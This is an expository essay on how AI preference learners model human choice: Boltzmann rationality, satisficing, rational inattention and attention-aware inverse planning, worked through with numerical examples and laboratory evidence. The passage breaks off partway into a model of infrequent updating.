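# Modelling limited attention, infrequent updating and limited planning when AI systems learn human preferences

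## What does a system assume about people when it learns what they want?

Preference learning is the part of machine learning in which a computer system infers people's preferences from their behaviour. Engineers use it when nobody can write those preferences down. A programmer can score a game of chess in one line (1 for a win, −1 for a loss, 0 for a draw), but no comparable formula exists for a well-scrambled egg, a pleasant route home or a helpful answer to a medical question. Engineers instead collect examples of people driving, clicking, pushing a robot's arm aside or picking the better of two answers. An algorithm then searches for a *reward function*, a numerical score for outcomes, that would explain this behaviour. The *learner* is the system that does the inferring, or the training procedure behind it.

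A system cannot determine what a person wants from behaviour alone. Suppose a woman drives to work every morning on the slower of two roads. She may like the view, or she may never have noticed the faster road. She may have last compared the two six years ago, when the faster one was full of roadworks. Or she may choose the slower road because its first junction is always clear, without thinking ahead to the traffic lights beyond it. All four explanations are consistent with her behaviour, but she wants the slower road for its own sake only in the first. To infer her preferences, the system needs a *human model*, an assumption about how a person's preferences produce their behaviour.

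Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a belief in the light of evidence, has a definite place for that assumption:

P(reward | behaviour) ∝ P(behaviour | reward) × P(reward)

On the right, P(reward) is what the learner believed before it saw anything, and P(behaviour | reward) is the human model: how likely a person with those wants would be to act that way. The left side is the learner's belief afterwards. (The sign ∝ means "is proportional to"; a final rescaling makes the probabilities add up to one.)

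Suppose the learner starts out thinking the woman is equally likely to want scenery or speed, and that scenery-lovers take the slow road nine times in ten. If the human model predicts that speed-lovers take it one time in ten, seeing her take the slow road once raises the probability that she wants scenery from 50% to 90%. If the model instead predicts that speed-lovers take the slow road eight times in ten, because most of them have never heard of the other road, the same drive raises the probability only to 53%.

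### Demonstrations, comparisons and everyday choices

In a demonstration, a person performs the task and the learner watches. Ordinary reinforcement learning starts from a reward function and finds, by trial and error, the behaviour that earns the most reward. *Inverse reinforcement learning* starts from observed actions and infers the reward function behind them. Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell set out the problem and three algorithms for it in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (2000), assuming that the demonstrator acts optimally. They found that many reward functions make the same behaviour optimal, a problem they called degeneracy. A reward of zero for everything is always one of them, because every behaviour then earns the same. As a rule of thumb, Ng and Russell preferred the reward function under which the observed behaviour outperforms the alternatives by the widest margin.

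Comparisons require less of people. In *reinforcement learning from human feedback*, or RLHF, a language model writes two answers to the same request and a *rater*, a person who compares or scores AI outputs for training, picks the better one. Engineers use many such choices to fit a reward model, a network that scores any answer, so that the answers raters picked tend to score higher than the ones they rejected. They then train the language model to write answers that score well. *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* (2026) spells out RLHF's premise that people have a latent reward function and that their stated preferences follow from it, or at least that it is reasonable to model them this way.

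In 2026, developers still use human judgements of this kind, along with much else, to train large language models. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, paid crowd workers contribute "preference selection, safety evaluation, and adversarial testing", while post-training as a whole is meant to bring the models in line with the values in a written constitution. In a July summary of Gemini's training data, Google (2026) lists human-preference data alongside instruction-tuning and reinforcement learning data. OpenAI's card for GPT-5.6 refers less specifically to information that users, human trainers and researchers provide or generate.

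People mostly act for reasons of their own, as when they buy cars or drive home, rather than to teach a system or answer its questions. Economists have long inferred preferences from records of such behaviour, using methods known as dynamic discrete choice. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rawat and Rust, 2026) traces how the two fields separately arrived at much the same mathematics. One of its examples comes from Denmark, which has taxed new cars so heavily for so long that its history offers little guide to what a lower tax would do. Economists therefore estimated what car owners want from their choices under the high tax, then computed what those owners would do under a different one. The largest published application of inverse reinforcement learning that Rawat and Rust know of is in Google Maps, where Google's researchers fitted a route-preference function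 with 360 million parameters to 110 million trips. Its recommendations improved route quality by 16 to 24%.

*Reward-rational (implicit) choice* (Jeon, Milli and Dragan, 2020) showed that these kinds of evidence, and several more unusual ones, fit a single template. The learner treats each piece of behaviour as a choice from a set of options, each of which corresponds to something the robot might do. A demonstration is a choice from all the paths the person could have taken. When someone hits a robot's off switch, the options are that the robot stops or carries on, and the learner concludes that the person preferred it to stop.

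The template has the merit of making the designer state what the person was choosing from. For demonstrations, the designer has to guess, and Jeon and colleagues concede that a learner may get an unseen set of options wrong and so infer the person's rewards less accurately. For example, a learner might assume that the woman in the car chose between two roads when she had never heard of the fast one.

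### From values to probabilities

The learner also needs a rule that turns values into choices. Perfect maximisation is the simplest candidate, but it is brittle: if people always take the best option, then a single slip is enough to rule out their true reward function. The usual replacement is *Boltzmann rationality*, which Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, describe as the most common model of noisy choice in machine learning and AI alignment. A Boltzmann-rational person picks each option with probability proportional to the exponential of its value times a constant, β:

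P(option) ∝ exp(β × value of option)

The constant β, or *rationality parameter*, sets how strongly choices follow value. If three options have values 2, 1 and 0, then at β = 1 the person takes the best one about 67% of the time, the middle one 24% and the worst 9%. At β = 3 the person takes the best one about 95% of the time. At β = 0 the person chooses at random, and as β grows towards infinity the rule approaches perfect maximisation.

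With only two options the rule reduces to the *Bradley–Terry model*, after a 1952 paper on paired comparisons by the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry. RLHF commonly uses it to turn raters' picks into scores:

P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−β × (value of A − value of B)))

In the formula, the probability of picking A depends only on the gap between the two values. A learner can therefore use how often a person picks A to calculate this gap, which equals the log-odds of picking A divided by β.

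Suppose a person picks A over B 62% of the time. The odds are 62 to 38, or about 1.63 to 1, and the natural logarithm of 1.63 is about 0.5. A learner that assumes β = 1 infers that A is worth 0.5 more to the person than B. A learner that assumes β = 0.25, which means the person chooses much less reliably, infers that A is worth 2 more. Both estimates fit the data perfectly, yet they differ by a factor of four. Observing more choices between A and B would not remove this difference, because it comes from the value of β that each learner assumes.

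If β were the same for every choice a person makes, this would do little harm, because every gap would stretch or shrink by the same factor and their ranking would stay the same. But suppose A and B are long contracts, which the person skims, and C and D are ice creams. The person picks C over D 73% of the time, which gives log-odds of about 1, compared with about 0.5 for A over B. A learner that uses one β for everything infers that the choice of ice cream matters twice as much as the choice of contract. If the true β was 0.25 for the contracts and 1 for the ice creams, the real gaps are 2 and 1, so the choice of contract matters twice as much. *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* points out that standard methods treat β as one fixed number for the overall noisiness of human feedback, and proposes changing this.

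Economists and computer scientists also interpret the randomness differently, even though they use the same curve. In dynamic discrete choice, as Rawat and Rust explain, the person maximises utility without error, using information that the observer cannot see. The 38% of choices that went to B were therefore right at the time, for reasons missing from the data. Machine learning researchers usually treat the same 38% as mistakes. The difference hardly matters for predicting future choices, but a system acting on someone's behalf needs to distinguish errors it should correct from choices made for reasons it has missed.

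### Simon's good-enough chooser

Criticism of the perfect maximiser is older than any of these methods. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bounded Rationality* describes the maximiser as someone with complete information about the options, perfect foresight of their consequences and the means to solve what is typically a very complex optimisation problem. A classical chooser must attach a definite payoff to every possible outcome, rank all the payoffs consistently, and know either which outcome each action will bring or at least the probabilities. In *A Behavioral Model of Rational Choice* (1955), Herbert Simon found a "complete lack of evidence" that people perform these computations in situations of any complexity, and proposed building theories instead around the information and computing power people actually have. *Simon's bounded rationality* (Giarlotta and Petralia, 2024) dates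 the first appearance of the phrase "bounded rationality" to 1957.

Simon changed the classical picture in two ways. He separated the options a person considers from the larger set available to them, and he replaced the fine-grained scale of payoffs with a coarse one, on which an outcome is either satisfactory or not. The person's *aspiration level* marks the boundary. Someone selling a house might regard $15,000 as acceptable, anything above it as satisfactory and anything below as unsatisfactory. Simon suggested that when people examine options one after another, as they often do, they take the first satisfactory one and stop looking. This later became known as *satisficing*.

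Simon himself raised the objection that a seller would prefer $25,000 to $16,000, even if both offers were acceptable. Part of his answer was that offers arrive one at a time, and the seller may have to accept or refuse each one before seeing the next.

The saving in effort can be enormous. Simon estimated that sixteen moves from the middle of a chess game, eight by each player, allow about 10²⁴ legal continuations. When he looked for a clearly won position instead of the best possible one, he had to examine fewer than 100. This was a rough trial on two positions, but the gap is so wide that a more precise count would hardly change the conclusion.

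Satisficing complicates preference learning because the order in which a person meets the options affects what they choose. Suppose the seller accepts the $16,000 offer on Monday, and the $25,000 offer arrives on Thursday. A learner that later finds both offers on file and treats them as simultaneous options will count the sale as evidence that the seller prefers $16,000. A learner with the right human model will infer only that the seller's aspiration level was no higher than $16,000. If the seller had turned down $14,500 the week before, the level at that time was above $14,500. The sale carries no information about offers that came after it.

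The 62% from the earlier example can arise in the same way. Suppose A and B are both good enough for this person, who takes whichever comes first, and A comes first 62% of the time. A learner using the Bradley–Terry model will infer a value gap of 0.5 at β = 1, even though this gap reflects only the order of the list. The person may have no preference between the two, or may even like B better.

Knowing the order in which a person considered the options would do much to fix this, but often no record of it exists. A house seller's offers are dated, but a chess player who finds a forced mate has searched in private, and Simon admitted that he had "no theory that predicts the order" of such a search. Aspiration levels also change. In Simon's account, they rise when satisfactory options are easy to find and fall when such options are scarce, so a seller who accepts an offer in March that she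 refused in January may still want money just as much.

Jeon and colleagues describe a satisficing person as one whose reward falls short of the maximum by a fixed amount on average. The probability distribution that assumes nothing else is the Boltzmann rule, with a larger shortfall giving a smaller β, so they conclude that satisficing and Boltzmann rationality are equivalent. The mathematics is sound, but the equivalence holds only for a reduced version of Simon's idea. Their condition constrains only average reward and leaves out the order in which a person considers options, the point at which they stop, and the threshold an individual option must meet. The Boltzmann rule describes a satisficer well when the learner has no information about the order of search. When the order is known, or is consistently biased in one direction, the rule omits the information that explains the choice.

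### Why a limit is not noise

Three departures from the perfect maximiser matter most here. First, people attend to only part of the information available. In the economic theory of *rational inattention*, they weigh the benefit of learning more against the effort it takes. Second, people revisit their decisions only occasionally and follow the old plan in between. The economist Ricardo Reis built a formal model of this *infrequent updating*. Third, people plan only a few steps ahead, within a *planning budget*, the amount of search or look-ahead they do before acting. Any of the three could explain the woman on the slow road.

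The Boltzmann rule can represent such limits only through β, which describes errors made when choosing between options whose values the person already knows. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) points out that a perfectly Boltzmann person would have to estimate the value of every action perfectly. People with limited attention or foresight make mistakes earlier, when working out what the options are worth, and may then choose quite consistently based on the wrong values.

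Under the Boltzmann rule with any positive β, a person chooses the better of two options more often than the worse one, so a learner that collects enough comparisons will rank them correctly, even with the wrong β. But a limit can push a person's choices in the same direction every time. If the woman wants speed but does not know about the fast road, she takes the slow one every morning, and each morning makes a Boltzmann learner more confident in its wrong conclusion about what she wants.

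*Introduction to Bounded Rationality and Limited Information* (Dean, 2022) describes an experiment by the economists Andrew Caplin, Mark Dean and Daniel Martin that measures the difference. Twenty-two people chose among sums of money written out in words, such as "four plus eight minus four", with no time limit. Each option was worth its total in dollars, so everyone's ranking was clear once they had done the arithmetic. The table shows the percentage of choices in which people failed to take the best option.

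| Options on the list | Sums with 3 operations | Sums with 7 operations |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 7% | 24% |
| 20 | 22% | 56% |
| 40 | 29% | 65% |

The rise in failures down each column is little evidence against the Boltzmann rule, which also predicts that people will miss the best option more often on a longer list. The differences across a row are harder to reconcile with the rule. With ten options, the failure rate more than triples as the sums get longer, even though their length has no bearing on what people want. A learner with a single fixed β would have to attribute this change to the reward function, and would infer that people care less about money when the arithmetic is longer.

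One defence of the Boltzmann rule is that β need not stay fixed. *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards from Multiple Feedback Types* (2022) reports that a noisy-rational model with a learned β can approximate many known systematic biases, and that this improves the inferred rewards. This is a serious point in the rule's favour, and a separate β for long sums would probably account for much of the pattern in the table. But lowering β only reduces the weight a choice carries as evidence, and cannot represent a bias towards whatever came first on the list. *The Boltzmann Policy Distribution* (2022) goes further, arguing that if the rule cannot explain what people do when the reward is known, no one can use it to recover the correct reward from behaviour alone. That may be too strong for a system that needs only a rough ranking, but it seems right that the rule's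 defenders should bear the burden of proof.

If random noise is too crude a model of human error, a system needs some way to choose among the alternatives. Infinitely many mental mechanisms could produce any given behaviour, so Lieder and Griffiths (2020), in *Resource-rational analysis*, narrow the options by assuming that people are *resource-rational*, meaning that they make the best use of limited time, memory and computation. This standard comes from AI research on bounded optimality, where a program is optimal for a machine if no other program the machine could run would do better. Applying the standard to the human mind lets a theorist derive mental shortcuts from a person's goals and limits, whereas earlier work tended to add biases to a list one at a time. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues recommend this approach for preference learners because any list of biases will leave some out, and a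 learner free to invent whatever bias fits the data can reach absurd conclusions, such as that people are trying to get the opposite of what they want.

Dean names two weaknesses in this approach. The theorist may pick the wrong constraint, and deciding how hard to think itself takes thought, which starts a regress. Simon's work suggests a third, which is that people generally do not know the cost of search. He saw that one could include this cost in the payoff and calculate how long to keep searching, but he declined to do so for that reason. An appendix to his 1955 paper works out the best acceptance price for the house on each day, which requires almost complete information about future offers. Simon expected a real seller to start with a high price, watch what offers arrive, and raise or lower the price until an offer meets it. A learner that assumed this seller had done the full calculation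 would mistake her trial and error for changes in what she wants.

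## How does costly attention shape choices, and can a learner allow for it?

People often skip information because finding it would take more effort than it is likely to be worth. The woman on the slow road could time both routes for two weeks, but if she doubts that the other road would save her much time, she may reasonably never try it. A learner may be able to model this kind of ignorance, because it depends on how much is at stake, what the person expected beforehand and how hard it is to find out more.

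In *Implications of rational inattention* (2003), the macroeconomist Christopher Sims described people who can act only on information that passes through a communication channel of limited capacity, as measured in Claude Shannon's mathematical theory of communication. In *Rational Inattention and Monetary Economics* (2010), he hoped that this approach would explain some of the frictions and delays seen in whole economies and in finance. *Rational Inattention to Discrete Choices* (Matějka and McKay, 2015) applied it to choices from a list of options, the kind of decision that preference learners usually observe.

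### The price of finding out

A model of costly attention needs a unit of information. *Entropy* measures how uncertain a belief is. To calculate it, we multiply each possibility's probability by the natural logarithm of that probability, add up the results and change the sign. A belief split evenly between two possibilities has an entropy of about 0.69, and certainty has an entropy of zero. The information someone acquires is the reduction in entropy, so settling an even question takes about 0.69 units, while going from 50% sure to 88% sure takes about 0.33.

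In the model, the person knows what the options are but not exactly what each is worth. Before choosing, they can investigate in any way they like, in as much detail as they like, about some options and not others. They pick the way of investigating that maximises

expected payoff − κ × information acquired

where κ, the *attention cost*, is the price of one unit of information. Sims had fixed the total amount of information a person could process. With a price instead of a fixed amount, people can pay more attention when more is at stake.

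The solution takes three steps. First, nobody should spend effort on a distinction they will not act on. If two findings would both lead a shopper to buy the kettle, telling them apart is wasted effort. The information she acquires is therefore exactly the information her action carries about the true state of the world, so we can leave signals and beliefs out of the problem. She only has to choose P(a | state), the probability of taking action a in each state.

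Second, consider making action a slightly more likely in one particular state. The person gains its payoff there, u(a, state), but matching their choices more closely to the state takes more attention. The marginal attention penalty is κ × ln[P(a | state) / P(a)], where P(a) is how often they take a, averaged across states. At the optimum, payoff minus penalty must be equal for every action the person takes in that state, since otherwise they could gain by shifting probability from one action to another.

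Rearranging that condition gives the result:

P(a | state) ∝ P(a) × exp(u(a, state) / κ)

Without P(a), this would be the Boltzmann rule with β = 1/κ. The two rules coincide when the options look alike before the person investigates, because P(a) is then the same for all of them and cancels. Matějka and McKay regard this as a new foundation for the standard rule, and it gives β a concrete meaning, which is how easily the person can learn about the options. It also implies that the Boltzmann rule should fail whenever people already expect some options to be better than others. P(a) then tilts their choices towards the options that looked promising at the start, and the tilt grows as information gets harder to obtain.

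### A plan that gets no attention

Suppose a phone company offers a customer a new plan every month. The new plan is either better than her old one by 2 or worse by 2, and she has to read the terms to find out which. If the two cases are equally likely, P(a) is one half for both the old plan and the new one. She chooses correctly 88% of the time at κ = 1 and 62% at κ = 4.

Partial attention is her best option here. At κ = 1, reading until she was certain would cost 0.69 and yield 1 on average, a net gain of 0.31. Reading until she is 88% sure costs 0.33 and yields 0.76 on average, a net gain of 0.43.

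Now suppose she has learned from experience that the new plan is better only one time in five. It is worth giving the new plan any chance of being picked only if the average of exp(u/κ) is above 1, where u is the new plan's utility relative to the old one's. At κ = 4 that average is 0.2 × e^0.5 + 0.8 × e^−0.5, or about 0.81, so she never reads the terms and never switches, even in months when switching would help her. She would read the terms only if the chance of a better plan were between 38% and 62%. Above 62%, she would take the new plan without reading them.

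The table compares her behaviour with what a Boltzmann learner infers if it knows which months were good and uses the right β for her, 1/κ. The true values are 2 and −2 in every row.

| Chance that the new plan is better | κ | She takes it when it is better | She takes it when it is worse | Value the learner infers when it is better | Value the learner infers when it is worse |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
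| 50% | 1 | 88% | 12% | 2 | −2 |
| 50% | 4 | 62% | 38% | 2 | −2 |
| 20% | 1 | 47% | 1.6% | −0.13 | −4.13 |
| 20% | 4 | 0% | 0% | no lower limit | no lower limit |

In the last row, every month of refusals lowers the learner's estimate further, and the learner infers strong dislike from the behaviour of someone who would be glad to have the plan one month in five. In the third row she does read the terms, but the learner's estimate still has the wrong sign for the good months.

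Both estimates in the third row are too low by 2.13, the effect of P(a), so the gap between them is still correct at 4. A learner that knows κ and observes a person in both good and bad months can therefore measure how much the difference matters to her without knowing what she expected. This method fails in the last row because she makes the same choice every month. A designer could raise the stakes instead. In this model, multiplying every payoff by four has the same effect as cutting κ to a quarter, so if the plans differed by 8, the customer at κ = 4 would behave as she does in the third row and start to read.

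Rationally inattentive people also depart from the Boltzmann rule when the list of options changes. Suppose a commuter is equally likely to choose the train or the red bus, and the city adds a blue bus that differs only in colour. The Boltzmann rule treats the blue bus as a third option of equal value, so it predicts that the train's share will fall from a half to a third. The economist Gerard Debreu criticised the rule on these grounds in 1960. The rationally inattentive commuter knows in advance that the buses are the same, treats them as one option and takes the train as often as before. A learner that uses the Boltzmann rule faces the same problem when a shopping site lists the same shirt twice.

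Adding an option can make an existing one more likely to be chosen. Someone may ignore a slightly risky option because a safe one is nearly as good and checking takes effort. If a third option is added that could bring a large gain or a large loss, checking becomes worthwhile, and what the person learns may favour the option they had been ignoring. Under a Boltzmann rule with fixed values and a fixed β, a new option can only make the existing ones less likely to be chosen.

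### Do people ration attention this way?

Caplin and Dean (2014), in *Revealed Preference, Rational Inattention, and Costly Information Acquisition*, tested these predictions with students at New York University. Each student saw a screen of 100 red and blue balls and had to judge whether 49 or 51 were red, with both equally likely. There was no time limit, so a student willing to count could always be right. A correct answer was worth $2, $10, $20 or $30 depending on the round, and the experimenters paid out on one question chosen at random.

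Accuracy rose from 62% with a $2 reward to 77% with a $30 reward. This is evidence against a fixed capacity, because people with a fixed capacity would do equally well at every reward. A second experiment added a risky third option to two fairly similar ones. In the state where the less popular of the original two paid more, students chose it 23% of the time before the addition and 39% once the riskiest version of the third option was available. The Boltzmann rule with a fixed β cannot produce that rise.

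The size of the improvement is harder to reconcile with Shannon's measure. If a dollar is always worth the same, 62% accuracy for $2 implies a κ of about $4. With that κ, students should have been right more than 99.9% of the time for $30. They were right 77% of the time, which implies a κ of about $25. Some of the discrepancy may come from averaging over students with very different attention costs, and some from students valuing $30 at less than fifteen times $2. But for the second explanation to account for the whole discrepancy, they would have to value $30 at only about two and a half times $2, which seems unlikely.

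Entropy also doesn't reflect how similar two states look, because it depends only on their probabilities. In a third experiment, the number of red balls was 29, 31, 69 or 71, all equally likely. The Shannon cost is the same for telling 29 from 31 as for telling 29 from 71, although anyone looking at the screen would find the second far easier.

Matějka and McKay accept that their results "depend crucially on the cost function". One of their two defences of that function is that it arises naturally if a person learns by asking yes-or-no questions with the same fixed cost each, since the total cost is then proportional to the expected number of questions. This suits someone querying a database better than someone inspecting coloured balls.

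Their other defence, which is more useful, is that the total cost need not be proportional to the information acquired. If each further unit costs more than the last, the same formula holds within any one decision, with κ as the cost of the last unit. A κ of $4 for a $2 question can then be consistent with a κ of $25 for a $30 question. But a learner can no longer measure κ on small choices and use it to interpret large ones, which is much of the reason it would want to know κ.

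Economists have also proposed other measures. A Columbia University reading list on rational inattention includes a 2022 paper by Caplin, Dean and John Leahy on generalising Shannon entropy, and another by Ambuj Dewan and Nathaniel Neligh on estimating the cost function from data. The general pattern is that prior expectations sway choices and people attend more closely when the stakes are higher. On this evidence, a learner can rely on that pattern more than on any number it calculates from the Shannon formula.

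### Running the model backwards

A learner could avoid assuming a particular cost of attention. Ordinary records of choices will not be enough for this, because they do not separate what people like from what they perceive, as Caplin (2016) observes in *Measuring and Modeling Attention*. The learner needs to know how often a person takes each option in each state of the world. For the phone customer, that means knowing which plan was actually better each month.

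With such records, two tests decide whether any attention cost at all could explain the behaviour. Caplin and Dean published them in 2015.

The first test, "no improving action switches", applies to each decision separately. If the plan was better on 70% of the occasions when the customer took it, then on those occasions she was, on average, 70% sure it was better. Given that belief, no other available option should have been better for her.

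The second test, "no improving attention cycles", compares decisions with each other. An example from the 2014 working paper has two equally likely states. In one decision, the right choice pays 10 in the first state and 20 in the second. In another, it pays 10 in both. Suppose someone is right two-thirds of the time in the first decision and three-quarters of the time in the second, whichever state holds. Their average payoffs are 10 and 7.5, a total of 17.5. Swapping the two levels of attention would have earned them 11.25 and 6.67, about 17.9 in all, for the same effort, so no attention cost can explain why they were more careful where less was at stake.

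Caplin and Dean proved that a person's choices pass both tests if and only if some attention cost makes all of those choices optimal. The result covers people who search through options one at a time and people who gather evidence in stages, as well as those with Shannon's cost. *Unifying Revealed Preference and Revealed Rational Inattention* (2021) shows that the second test is a special case of the classical requirement that a consumer's purchases not imply circular preferences.

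Choices that pass the tests also put limits on the cost of attention. In the experiment with the balls, students were 62% accurate when the reward was $2 and 15 percentage points more accurate when it was $30. That improvement was worth $4.50 on average at the higher reward, but would have been worth only $0.30 at the lower one. If a dollar is always worth the same, the extra attention cost them between $0.30 and $4.50. The range is wide, but calculating it requires no assumption about entropy, and testing more reward levels would narrow it.

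Across the three experiments, 75% of students showed no statistically significant violation of either test. Each decision was repeated only 50 times, so small violations could go undetected, which makes 75% a generous estimate of how many students followed the rules. The first experiment gives stronger support, because students lost clearly less money through violations than simulated people choosing at random would have.

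So far the analyst has known what people want, because everyone in the laboratory wants more money. Caplin and Dean extend the tests to unknown preferences by asking whether any set of values would let the choices pass. Some choices fail whatever the values. Suppose one of two closed boxes holds a mug and the other a pen. Offered only these, a person always takes the left one without checking. When an open box with a mug in it is added, the person ignores it, works out which closed box holds the mug and takes that. The second choice shows that the person prefers the mug and that checking takes no effort, since a mug was available without it. But then the person should also have checked when there were only two boxes.

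Krishnamurthy (2025), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning using Revealed Preferences and Passive Stochastic Optimization*, turns the tests into an algorithm for inverse reinforcement learning. In his motivating military example, an analyst watches a radar adapt to its surroundings and wants to know its objective. The analyst sees the true state and the radar's action but not what the radar observed, just as a learner sees the phone plan and the customer's decision but not which paragraphs she read.

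The algorithm writes both tests as linear inequalities, with the rewards and attention costs as unknowns, and a standard solver looks for values that satisfy them all. It returns a set of possible reward functions, all of which explain the behaviour equally well. Ordinary inverse reinforcement learning assumes that the person is maximising something, whereas this method can also find that no combination of reward function and attention cost fits the behaviour.

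The method requires the learner to watch the same person in at least two environments, because in a single environment any attention cost passes the test. The rewards must differ between environments while the prior beliefs and the cost of attention stay the same. If the phone company rewrote its terms in plainer language at the same time as it raised the stakes, the method would give wrong answers. It works best when the learner already knows either the reward or the cost. Krishnamurthy notes that the inequalities then narrow down the other, but if both are unknown, the test loses its power to discriminate. The inequalities always hold if the person is assumed to be indifferent to everything and to have no attention cost, so Krishnamurthy requires solutions to satisfy them by some margin. The margin rules out this trivial answer, but it does not tell the learner which of the remaining ones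 is true.

The method's main application to human behaviour is a study of YouTube by Hoiles, Krishnamurthy and Pattanayak (2019), *Rationally Inattentive Inverse Reinforcement Learning Explains YouTube Commenting Behavior*. They sorted videos into segments in two ways, by YouTube's categories and by using a neural network to cluster thumbnails and descriptions. They treated the people who watched and commented on each segment, about 3,500 viewers per group, as a single rationally inattentive agent. The state was a video's popularity, measured by its view count, and the action was the group's response, measured by the number of comments and by likes and dislikes. They measured the attention cost with Rényi mutual information, which is related to Shannon's measure.

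Most groups' behaviour was consistent with the model, a result Hoiles and colleagues call surprising. The fitted model also predicted commenting accurately. The groups appeared to prefer commenting on videos they perceived as popular.

This shows that the tests can run on a very large public dataset, but it is weaker evidence about what viewers want. Passing the tests means least when the reward and the cost of attention are both unknown, as they were here. A group of 3,500 people also has no single attention span, and individuals who want quite different things could produce an average that looks like one inattentive person. In the laboratory, money provided an independent check on the answer, but there is no comparable check on the utilities recovered for YouTube commenters.

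Shoppers may be a more promising subject, since their purchases and the prices they paid are on record. Goethe University Frankfurt's *New article in Quantitative Marketing and Economics* describes work by Sergey Turlo and colleagues that uses rational inattention to model consumers who ignore important product features.

### Planning with only some of the objects

The phone customer makes one decision at a time, but a driver makes hundreds in a row, and the state of the world includes every car, cone, child and puddle on the street. Calculating the best possible signal about all of that would be infeasible. Mark Ho and colleagues (2022) proposed a simpler account, *value-guided construal*, in which a person forms a *construal*, a picture of the situation that contains only some of the objects, and then plans as if the others weren't there.

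Banerjee, Cornelisse and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating cognitive biases with attention-aware inverse planning*, illustrate it with overtaking. A driver wants to pass the car in front, a second car is in the passing lane, and a third is parked at the roadside. A plan that leaves out the car in the passing lane may end in a crash. A plan that leaves out the parked car is just as good as one that includes it, and there is less to keep in mind. A sensible driver with limited attention therefore represents two cars and forgets the third. In symbols, each construal has a value:

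value of a construal = value of the plan it leads to, carried out in the real world − number of objects in it

This formula has the same structure as rational inattention, a benefit minus a penalty. The penalty is per object instead of per unit of entropy, which is an equally strong assumption but much easier to compute with.

People also have habits of attention that the current task does not justify. For example, a driver from North Dakota learns to watch for ice, while one from southern California may not. Banerjee and colleagues add a weight for each type of object, positive for a habit of noticing it and negative for a habit of ignoring it. The simulated driver picks a construal with probability proportional to the exponential of its value plus these weights, and keeps it for the whole trip.

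*Attention-aware inverse planning* inverts this model to infer a driver's habits from observed drives. For each possible construal, the learner calculates how likely the observed drive would be if the driver had planned with it. The learner averages these likelihoods, giving more weight to construals that a driver with given habits would be likely to form. It then searches for the habits that make the observed drives most probable.

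The first tests used a small grid world. Reaching the goal earns 100 points, hitting a parked car loses 100 and ends the trip, and driving into a traffic cone loses 10. Ice has no penalty itself, but 40% of the time it makes the car slip sideways into whatever is there. In one scenario, a driver with unlimited attention steers around both patches of ice. A driver with a moderate habit of ignoring ice crosses the first patch but avoids the second. A driver with a strong habit crosses both and risks hitting the parked cars.

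Banerjee and colleagues simulated 1,000 drivers with random habits of noticing or ignoring ice, cones and parked cars, and gave the learner 125 drives from each, spread over 25 scenarios. The learner recovered the weights for ice and cones well across a wide range, but those for parked cars less accurately. The penalty for hitting a parked car is so large that even drivers inclined to ignore parked cars usually have reason to notice them, so the habit has little effect on how they drive. This inaccuracy hardly affects predictions of the next drive, but it would matter if the learner had to predict what a driver would do when the stakes were lower.

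They then asked whether a standard learner could do as well by attributing everything to reward. They generated 100 drives by a driver who tended to ignore ice and notice cones, and gave the standard learner the true rewards, which was a considerable head start. The learner could add a bonus for driving on ice, in effect treating the driver as liking ice, and another for driving on ice between cones. It could also adjust how random the driver's actions were and how much the driver cared about the future.

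That explanation did not fit. The original driver crossed two patches between the cones about equally often, while the best imitation crossed the first and largely avoided the second. The imitation was also more erratic and sometimes failed to reach the goal. Whatever bonus a driver gets for crossing ice, it still knows that the ice is slippery and plans for the slip, unlike a driver who has not noticed the ice.

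This is good evidence that a false belief about the world cannot always be modelled as an unusual preference, but it comes from one scenario that the researchers chose to make the point. A standard learner with a separate bonus for every patch might have imitated the driver more closely, but only by memorising one street, and the bonuses would be of little use on the next. The attention-aware learner's better fit was inevitable because its own model had generated the data.

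To test a more realistic setting, the team used ten traffic scenes from a public dataset of real roads released by the self-driving car company Waymo. The scenes involved merging, yielding and lane changes, where overlooking the wrong vehicle can cause a crash. Planning afresh for every construal would have been too slow, so the team took a neural network already trained to drive and hid some vehicles from it. Each simulated driver could attend to only one other vehicle at a time. The team aimed to recover habits of attention related to that vehicle's position, its heading and whether it was on course to collide.

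The learner recovered these habits reliably for 215 simulated drivers. It needed 80 short drives from each, about 12 minutes of driving in total, and roughly three and a half minutes of computing on a laptop once the values of the construals were ready. The data and computing time required are therefore unlikely to stop engineers from using such models.

The drivers whose habits the learner recovered were all simulated, although the other vehicles in the Waymo scenes followed the recorded paths of real traffic. The experiment confirms that the estimation works when the model of attention is correct, but it doesn't test whether the model is correct for people. The simulated drivers kept one construal for the whole trip, whereas real drivers glance around and change their minds along the way. The researchers also supplied the list of possible habits, so the learner could not have discovered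 a habit that wasn't on it.

For preference learning, the greater limitation is that the learner knew the reward. It used what drivers wanted to work out what they overlooked, but a preference learner knows neither. Banerjee and colleagues leave estimating both at once to future work. Even if a computer could do the calculation, drivers' behaviour might not contain enough information to determine both.

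## What does a choice reveal if people seldom revisit it?

The phone customer got a new offer every month and decided each time how closely to read it. With most standing arrangements, such as an insurance plan, a pension contribution or a streaming subscription, a person chooses once and the arrangement continues until they change or cancel it. In a company's records, each month without a change can look like another choice, although the person may not have thought about it since the first one.

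### Choosing when to think again

*Inattentive Consumers* (Reis, 2004) models a person who must spend money or effort each time she gathers information and works out what to do. She might pay a financial adviser, or put up with the time and annoyance of doing the sums herself. At each review she decides how much to spend from then on and when to review again. Until that date she follows the plan, whatever happens to her income. *Inattentive Producers* (Reis, 2005) applies the same idea to firms that set prices. Both papers appeared in journals in 2006.

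In Sims's theory, people can take in a little information all the time, whereas Reis assumes that consumers learn everything relevant at each review and nothing in between. He calls this assumption extreme but defends it as much easier to work with. He also considers the objection that people cannot help noticing some things, such as a baker seeing how many loaves she sold today. He replies that noticing may take no effort, but working out what the news means for next month's prices still does. If he is right, an AI system cannot infer that a customer reconsidered her subscription just because she opened an email about a price rise.

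A simplified version of the problem, which leaves out interest and risk, shows how long a person should wait between reviews. Suppose a review costs K and produces a perfect plan. The plan then goes out of date, and the loss from following it grows by c dollars a month with each month of age. Over an interval of d months, the losses add up to cd²/2, or cd/2 a month on average. The reviews themselves cost K/d a month, so

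average monthly cost = K/d + cd/2

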